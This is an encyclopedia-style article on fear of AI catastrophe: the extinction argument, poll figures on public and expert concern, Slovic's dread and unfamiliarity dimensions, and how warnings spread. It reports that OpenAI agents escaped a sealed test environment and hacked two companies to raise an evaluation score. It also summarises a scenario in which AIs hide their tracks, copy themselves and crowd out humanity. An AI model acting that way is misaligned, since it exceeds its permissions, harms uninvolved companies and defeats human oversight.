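# Fear of AI catastrophe: how it spreads, what it does to people, and how it affects policy

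## What people fear from AI, and how belief, worry and anxiety differ

Fear of AI catastrophe is the fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. Researchers call the possibility of either outcome an existential risk. The fear is mostly about systems more capable than today's, and above all about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For decades the idea was confined to a small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and novelists. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it became a subject of opinion polls and legislative debate. Some of the people who now voice this fear work for companies that build AI.

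### The argument that AI could cause extinction

In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, the psychologist Mandel (2023) gives a version of the argument for AI catastrophe that most people in the debate would recognize. Suppose engineers build a system that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks. It would run faster than humans and, unlike them, could probably read its own source code, rewrite it and run copies of the result. Each improved version would be better at producing the next, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. The result would be a system far smarter than anyone who might want to correct it. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping such a system's goals in line with human goals, a difficulty that specialists call the alignment problem, and humans would be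 the weaker side if those goals diverged.

An AI could cause this kind of catastrophe without malice, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computers, and harder to reach if somebody can switch the system off. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, described one possible course of events in a July 2026 commentary that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In Soares's account, future AIs learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and raise their own intelligence. They develop their own technology and end up running automated factories and data centers that multiply until they crowd humanity out.

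On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the open internet, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents then hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident supports the middle step of the argument, that an AI system can pursue a goal by means its makers tried to rule out. It has little bearing on whether an AI system could improve itself without limit or defeat a determined human response.

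People who reject the argument usually reject one of those steps. Some doubt that self-improvement would be sudden, and others think alignment may be easier than the argument assumes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard event in March 2026 at which the physicist Greg Kestin suggested to Soares that today's language models may be better placed to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing. There are no past cases to settle the dispute. Mandel points out that there are not even closely comparable cases from which to work out a probability, and that both sides rely heavily on loose analogies. The estimates therefore differ enormously.

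### The fears that surround it

People who say AI frightens them rarely have only extinction in mind. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the population of Germany, about 71 things that AI might do or become within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on separate scales for whether the thing would happen, from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), and how risky it was to them personally, from −100 (low risk) to +100 (high risk).

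| In ten years, AI… | Expected to happen | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +68.4 |
| supervises our private life | +55.6 | +67.1 |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +48.7 |
| divides society | +42.4 | +46.7 |
| leads to personal loneliness | +25.9 | +39.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | +57.2 |
| threatens my professional future | −17.8 | +15.1 |
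| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 |

On average, these respondents leaned toward thinking that humans will lose control of AI, but away from thinking that AI will destroy humanity. They accepted much of the argument for extinction but not its conclusion. They also expected AI to destroy many jobs, though not their own.

The risk ratings need careful interpretation because respondents rated the end of humanity below the loss of many jobs, whereas a rating of severity alone would put it first. They may have rated it lower partly because they thought it unlikely. This can't be a general rule, though, because Brauner and colleagues found no significant link across all 71 statements between how likely people thought an outcome was and how risky they rated it. Respondents also answered quickly, with half finishing the whole questionnaire in under ten minutes.

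A 2025 University of Zurich study also found that most people worry more about the immediate harms of AI than about a theoretical future in which it threatens humanity. Some campaigners argue, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) does, that public concern about jobs, relationships and mental health can make AI a more prominent political issue, and so create demand for measures that would reduce the larger dangers too. Fears about meaning and purpose are harder to isolate in surveys, where they tend to appear as worries about loneliness, laziness or a declining need for other people.

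### Four things that "afraid of AI" can mean

A headline that says people are afraid of AI may rest on any of four measurements.

A belief about AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely it is. In AI circles, a person's estimate for existential catastrophe is called their p(doom). Worry is a feeling of unease about the danger, and it comes and goes. Lasting anxiety is more severe, because it is hard to control and interferes with sleep, work or relationships. To diagnose generalized anxiety disorder, for instance, a clinician looks for excessive worry about several areas of life, on most days for at least six months, with significant distress or impairment. Support for a policy differs from all of these because it is a preference about what governments or companies should do.

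A single score for "fear of AI" cannot show that someone believes the danger is serious but rarely worries about it. Suppose an actuary named Marta puts the chance that AI ends humanity this century at 20%. She thinks about it perhaps twice a year, usually because somebody else brings it up, and she sleeps well. She would rank among the more alarmed people in her country in a survey of beliefs, but her answers to a wellbeing survey would show no sign of a problem. Her support for policy also depends on the question. She agrees that governments should treat the danger as a priority, but she would vote against a ban on superintelligence because she expects other countries to ignore it.

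Survey answers show a similar difference between how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much priority they give to preventing it. Kestin and Soares asked the same 89 people at the Harvard event about both. Before the talk began, 57% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or higher, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. But 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so at least 36% of the group must have backed the priority while giving a probability below 40%. Those views are consistent, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that probably won't burn down. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they do show that the same people can answer the two questions very differently.

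On average, the German respondents thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity. Yet when Brauner and colleagues asked them to choose one main aim for AI governance, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, far more than chose any other aim. Higher perceived likelihood also does not always mean higher perceived risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts thought the listed AI developments were more likely than the public did, but rated them as less risky.

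Researchers have tried to separate belief, worry and anxiety in their questionnaires, with mixed success. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* defines risk perception as a judgment of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It treats AI anxiety as a general emotional response, which a person can have without any view about their own job. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* likewise defines perceived threat as a judgment about consequences, not as fear, but a calm person and a frightened one could both agree with its sample item, "I am concerned that using AI may lead to unforeseen negative consequences". Questionnaires specifically about AI anxiety record unease and do not diagnose a disorder. One example is the questionnaire in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025),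 which measured nine dimensions of AI anxiety in 1,151 adults.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some dangers alarm people far more than their death tolls would predict, and researchers were asking why before the debate about AI began. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarized the best-known answer in *Perception of risk* (1987). It comes from an approach called psychometric because it measures people's judgments with rating scales.

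Researchers asked people to rate a long list of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills at once or years later, and whether scientists understand it. They averaged the answers to give each hazard a profile, then looked at which characteristics rose and fell together across hazards. Hazards rated as uncontrollable, for example, also tended to be rated as catastrophic and fatal. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces correlated ratings with fewer underlying dimensions, they reduced the characteristics to two main dimensions. Slovic's map of 81 hazards, drawn from 18 characteristics, uses these two dimensions as its axes.

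*Dread* combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, involuntary exposure and a gut feeling of horror. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called unknown risk, combines newness, invisibility, delayed harm and being poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. Raters in an early study of 30 hazards put nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They judged X-rays, which also involve radiation, to be more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful. Dread is more closely related to laypeople's judgments than unfamiliarity is. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople consider it and the more strictly they want government to regulate it, whereas experts' judgments follow expected deaths more closely. The scores are averages that describe hazards, so a high dread score for nuclear power does not mean that the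 typical rater often worried about it.

Judging by the traits that make up the two dimensions, AI catastrophe should score very high on both. By definition it is uncontrollable and fatal to everyone, including people who never chose the risk. It is also new and in the future, nobody can observe it, and experts disagree about it. The nearest measurement supports only part of this inference.

That measurement comes from *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 Italian workers rated seven digital hazards on dread and unfamiliarity. Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven. It ranked in the middle on dread, below malware and identity theft, and scored 3.94 out of 7 on overall riskiness, lower than everything except internet browsing. As in the older studies, workers who dreaded it more also judged it riskier, while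 unfamiliarity made almost no difference. The definition they read described tools that produce text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, and did not mention loss of control or extinction. Chatbots and superintelligence may sit far apart on Slovic's map, even though both are called AI. Better evidence may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2028. It is presented as the first systematic study of how the public responds to human extinction and to the catastrophes that could cause it, including AI.

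### Public warnings from 2014 to July 2026

Two famous people first brought the extinction argument to a mass audience. In October 2014 Elon Musk said at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and suggested national and perhaps international oversight. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Elon Musk signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*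 reported that some people on the initial list of signatories denied any involvement.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The statement named the danger bluntly but proposed no specific action, which made it easy for people who disagreed about what to do to sign it.

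The Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, was much more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 prominent first signers and listed mass unemployment and the loss of freedom and dignity among their concerns, so everyday fears and the fear of catastrophe now appeared together. The number of signers later passed 50,000. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, they included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

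The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents and before the resignation and warnings of that September. All its signers worked at companies developing frontier AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 by August 2. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. An early tally that thezvi quotes found that roughly 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, with by far the highest share at Anthropic. The letter is therefore better evidence about senior people than about the typical employee.

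The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder stressed that it called only for the ability to slow development, not for a stop or pause. It warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, but it never mentioned extinction. thezvi thought the omission was deliberate and wise, since it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Soares thought the statement played down a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilization at 2 to 20% and others who put it above 90%.

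A signature on this letter shows a policy preference but very little about the signer's p(doom) or state of mind. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, signed believing the world might soon urgently want one, or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop.

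## How many people and experts are afraid

In four polls from October 2025 to September 2026, the share of Americans who think or fear that AI could end humanity ranged from about a quarter to three quarters. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the pollsters asked.

The lowest figure, 27%, comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) in the American magazine The Argument, and is the share of voters who thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. YouGov (2025), polling for Yahoo, found that 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll by POLITICO and the London pollster Public First, 63% rated the risk as moderate or higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial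 Intelligence* (2026) and includes everyone who was at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

| Poll | What people judged | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 1,770 adults, October 23–27, 2025 | 53% likely |
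| POLITICO/Public First | How large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 2,064 adults, September 13–15, 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | US adults, published September 30, 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

In date order, these results would mean that fear halved over the winter and then nearly tripled in four months. Pollsters who asked the same question repeatedly found no such swings.

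### Why the figures range from 27% to 73%

"Likely" refers to probability, and many people take it to mean better than even odds. "At least a moderate risk" mixes probability with severity, so someone who puts the chance at 5% can reasonably choose it. "Concerned" is even less precise, because people may be concerned that extinction is probable or that it would be terrible however improbable, and their answer doesn't show which. Marta, the actuary who puts the chance at 20% and sleeps well, would fall outside The Argument's 27%, inside POLITICO's 63% and probably inside Quinnipiac's 73%.

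The gap between the two "likely" questions is harder to explain. It is too large to come from The Argument polling registered voters while YouGov polled all adults. Roughly seven in ten American adults are registered, so even if every unregistered adult thought extinction likely, the total would still be below 53%. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than extinction, and some respondents may have pictured a ruined society with survivors. "Likely" is also easier to accept when there is no deadline, and Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* described the Yahoo result without one.

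The reported level of concern depends as much on the cut-off as on the question. In the POLITICO poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none. A journalist could truthfully report 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers were counted. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the widest count and called it terror, though the question was about risk.

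YouGov and Rethink Priorities both polled Americans in April 2023, but they worded their questions differently and got different results. YouGov found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that set out partly to replicate YouGov's work, asked 2,444 adults about specific time periods. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Asking whether people were "concerned" also produced a higher figure than asking how much they worried. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried about AI little or not at all and that fewer than 10% worried a lot.

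The answer options can also change a poll's result. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good. Gallup asked about society in general and offered a middle answer, equal harm and good, which 52% chose. People who lean only slightly toward harm could choose that answer in Gallup's poll, but had to pick a side or decline to answer in Quinnipiac's.

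Some survey questions include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized two of the open letters calling for a halt, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards can agree and still be an optimist, and "significant harm" can mean something much less severe than extinction.

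### What repeated questions show

The longest American series that tracks opinion by repeatedly asking the same kind of sample the same question is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

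Nearly all of that increase came in one jump, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question was worded somewhat differently (Pew Research Center, 2026), but that doesn't affect the jump, which occurred between two later surveys.

The average has been flat since 2023, but the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least worried group in 2021 and are now about as worried as any other age group. The same shift appears in Gallup's survey with Bentley University, where 47% of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

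Gallup's overall figure was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the apparent trend depends on the starting year. The rise since 2025 looks like a sharp turn against AI, but it only returned the figure to about its 2023 level.

All of these questions concern AI in general. For extinction itself, the closest thing to a trend comes from YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults that November, and 43% were. A late 2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* used almost the same words and found 36%. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The June sample had a margin of error of about 4 points, so if March's was similar, the six-point rise is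 barely larger than chance alone could produce. Over those two years, concern about extinction dipped and recovered rather than rising steadily.

Concern has since split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty may be part of the reason, since President Trump has dismissed the warnings. The gap is smaller when the question is worded differently. In the POLITICO poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

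The best-designed recent series consists of only two surveys. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one in February and March 2026 and another in June and July. 1,241 people answered both, so the center could distinguish real changes of mind from differences between samples. The share expecting AI's effect on the United States over ten years to be negative went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change well within sampling error. Yet opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, a change far outside sampling error.

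Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks fears about AI against other fears. In 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Fears of AI replacing people at work and damaging personal relationships were both in the top 25. These fears are about institutions and livelihoods, and they do not show that fear of extinction reached the top ten. A fear can also rise in the ranking because other fears have faded.

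Frequent users of AI have been more worried about it than non-users in one survey and less worried in another. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, which asked about AI's effect on the country more generally, 29% of heavy users expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of non-users. Both surveys may be right, because the groups changed. In early 2023 frequent users were a small set of enthusiasts who had probably heard the extinction argument. By 2026 they included a large part of the workforce, and many of the people who still avoided AI did so because they disliked it.

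### Whether the warnings of September 2026 changed opinion

Landymore reports that a researcher left Anthropic in the second week of September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called on the leading companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. Pollsters were surveying people within days, and their numbers were high. Most of those questions have no earlier results for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings had an effect.

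The POLITICO poll, which began on September 13, and Quinnipiac's question about human survival each measured opinion only once. The high 73% figure means little, because in March, months before the warnings, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had already found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but this is also a single measurement.

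Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53%. The warnings didn't raise this figure, but the question is a poor test of their effect, because someone could come to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone in 2040 and still expect AI to be useful in their daily life until then.

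YouGov's reports give more support to the idea that opinion moved. In its poll of September 18–21, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The rise in liberals' fear of extinction from 2023 to 2026 also fits, but that period covers the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, the letter from AI company staff a week later, and three years of political argument, as well as the warnings themselves.

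Concern about AI's larger dangers was probably higher in late September than in the spring, but nobody has shown how much of the difference the warnings caused. A third round of Annenberg's survey with the same respondents would be a better test than any of the September polls. The second round closed on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it would be an unusually clean baseline for measuring later changes.

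### Outside the United States

British polls show the same gap between fear of AI and fear of extinction. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In the first year, 5% chose robots or AI, and YouGov (2023) reported a 10-point increase in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, found that only 18% said they thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

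More recent British fears are mostly economic. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found in May that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported that in the same research, 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. After the September warnings, YouGov titled its British results *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so concern probably grew outside the United States too.

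Outside Britain and Germany, there is less evidence, and it often concerns AI in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2021) of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Respondents in richer countries mostly expressed worry or futuristic expectations, while those in developing countries were more enthusiastic. South Koreans stood out for stressing AI's usefulness. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current levels of concern.

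GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, found that even the balance between optimism and concern varied between surveys. A difference of 10 or 20 points between national polls with different wording shows very little, so ranking countries by fear would require asking the same questions in each.

### Why so few people treat it as a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The magazine calculated that 25% of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and included it. Rounding could make that 1% or 3%, but either way, at least half of the voters who prioritized AI did not think it was likely to cause extinction. They were presumably concerned about jobs, children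 or electricity bills instead.

The magazine's title describes this as not caring, which overstates what the numbers show. Voters could name only two issues, so a person struggling to pay rent may list the cost of living and health care while caring a great deal about AI. Still, it is strange to expect the end of humanity and rank it third or lower. There are several possible explanations.

Some respondents may have had no settled view until the pollster asked. Rethink Priorities warned about "pseudo-opinions", which people produce on the spot to be helpful or to finish the survey. The large effects of wording fit this explanation, but Annenberg's repeat interviews suggest that not all answers about AI are made up on the spot. People's answers about AI's effect on the country were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect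 one. Answers about extinction, which most people consider less often, could easily be less steady.

A second possibility is that people hold the belief weakly. They have heard the argument and find it plausible, so they agree when asked, but they have never worked out how it should affect their vote. Unlike people who invent an answer on the spot, they already held the belief before the interview and might give the same answer in a second one.

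There is better evidence that many people who expect a catastrophe think it is far off. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of people expect one within 10 years and 22% within 50. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then shift abruptly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. Annenberg's figures also fit this account, because the attitude that changed most in 2026 was about data centers, which people can see.

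Helplessness could also explain why people don't rank AI as a top priority for politicians. Someone who believes that nothing can stop AI has no reason to make it a priority for them. But large majorities tell pollsters they want more regulation, which is hard to reconcile with helplessness unless those people want rules but doubt that anyone will write effective ones.

Pollsters could test these explanations because they predict different results. If the survey itself produced the belief, many people should reverse their answers in a second interview. If people rank AI low because catastrophe seems far off, those who expect it within ten years should rank AI much higher than those who expect it in fifty. If they rank it low because they feel helpless, hearing about a policy that would work should move it up their list. Until someone runs those tests, the 6% is the safer number for predicting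 an election, while the 27% is more useful for judging which arguments voters may accept.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of experts, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. It is an average of the probabilities researchers gave, not the share of researchers who expected such an outcome.

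Wording affected the experts' answers too. Some were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Describing a vivid path to disaster evidently makes the disaster seem more probable, even to people who build AI.

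Forecasting panels have given lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought AI specialists and other experts together with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Participants exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to be accurate. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

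The forecasters' figure may not be more accurate than the researchers'. The same superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated its progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute also did not find that people with better short-term accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections or mathematics contests may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

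A later project by the institute examined why informed people disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, and had them work through each other's arguments for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Neither group's estimates had changed much. Much of the disagreement was about starting assumptions. The skeptics thought that drastic changes to the world are rare and usually slow, so the burden of proof lay with anyone predicting one. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous by default.

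Experts' concern also seems to be related to how well they know the arguments. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or worried people may go looking for them.

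All of these samples leave people out. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted took part, and those with strong feelings about the subject, in either direction, may have been more likely to reply. Surveys of published authors miss many staff at companies that no longer publish their most advanced work. They also miss most specialists in war, politics or disaster response, who know more than computer scientists about whether a society could fight back. Many experts in the 2022 tournament had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded research on AI risk for years, and those ties may have raised their estimates. All of these answers predate 2026, so the 5% figure shouldn't be quoted as the current view of AI researchers.

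### Where experts and the public disagree

Experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI in general. In a 2024 Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. In the German comparison in *Perception Gaps*, 119 academic experts also expected more benefit than the public did. When judging the overall value of a development, the experts gave benefits more weight relative to risks than the public did. The two groups could therefore agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether the technology is worth having. Their views were close on AI diagnosing illness and on its use by criminals, but far apart on letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions.

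Many experts who are optimistic about AI overall also take the risk of extinction seriously. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. A researcher with that view could say they were excited about AI in Pew's survey, choose "moderate risk" in POLITICO's and answer "unlikely" in The Argument's.

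The public and the experts may also be thinking of different dangers. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. The extinction argument centers on the second danger, which was also the subject of the September warnings.

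## How a warning from inside an AI company becomes mass alarm

The warnings of September 2026 began with seven posts on X by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Anthropic. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Coxon had never posted there before. paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) records that five days later the first post had 169 million views and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. More famous people had made the same argument for years to much smaller audiences. Risk researchers have two theories of how a familiar claim can suddenly spread like this.

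### The social amplification of risk

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and other colleagues tried to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar, while others that kill thousands of people a year cause hardly any. They called their explanation the social amplification of risk, after the electronic amplifier, which strengthens a weak signal.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leaked document or a resignation. Few people witness it. The rest receive a signal, which is a message about what happened and what it may imply. The signal travels through what Kasperson and colleagues called stations, which can be people, such as scientists or friends, or organizations, such as newspapers, campaign groups or government agencies. Each station leaves out some of the message, stresses other parts, adds an interpretation and passes the result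 on. Amplification is more likely when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it in public, when people tell it dramatically and when it calls up powerful symbols.

People then worry, argue, avoid a product or demand new rules, and their responses affect others who had nothing to do with the original event. For example, house prices fall near a chemical plant, or a whole industry loses the public's trust because of one company's mistake. Kasperson and colleagues called these ripple effects, and a large ripple can become a new event that starts the process again. Stations can also weaken a signal, as with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes many lung cancers but has rarely caused much alarm.

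The framework is better at describing past episodes than at predicting which signals will grow. The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a correct level of alarm to compare with. Epidemiologists can roughly establish that level for radon by estimating the deaths it causes. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so the framework can help to show that alarm grew after a warning, but not that it became excessive.

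### Availability cascades

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific mechanism, which they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Repetition makes a danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely, so more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein thought two motives kept this loop going.

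One reason alarm spreads is that people learn from what others appear to believe. Suppose ten people must decide whether a danger is real. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and they announce their verdicts in turn. The first two get hints of danger and say there is danger. The third gets a hint of safety, but two verdicts outweigh one hint, so a sensible third person also says there is danger. Everyone after that reasons the same way. All ten end up agreeing because of the first two hints, and if the danger is not real, both of those hints will be wrong one time in nine.

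The other motive is fear of standing out. People adjust what they say to avoid looking foolish or callous. A doubter who keeps quiet makes the belief seem more widely shared than it is, which makes it harder for the next doubter to speak. The same fear can also keep a belief from spreading, because people who hold it stay silent while it is not yet respectable. Many may then speak up at once after someone well regarded does.

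Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a true warning can start a cascade in the same way as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence either way about whether his warning was better founded than earlier ones.

### September 6 to 13, 2026

On Sunday, September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post calling for "extreme caution" and a coordinated slowdown. A few days earlier, OpenAI had told reporters that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform humans at a wide range of tasks.

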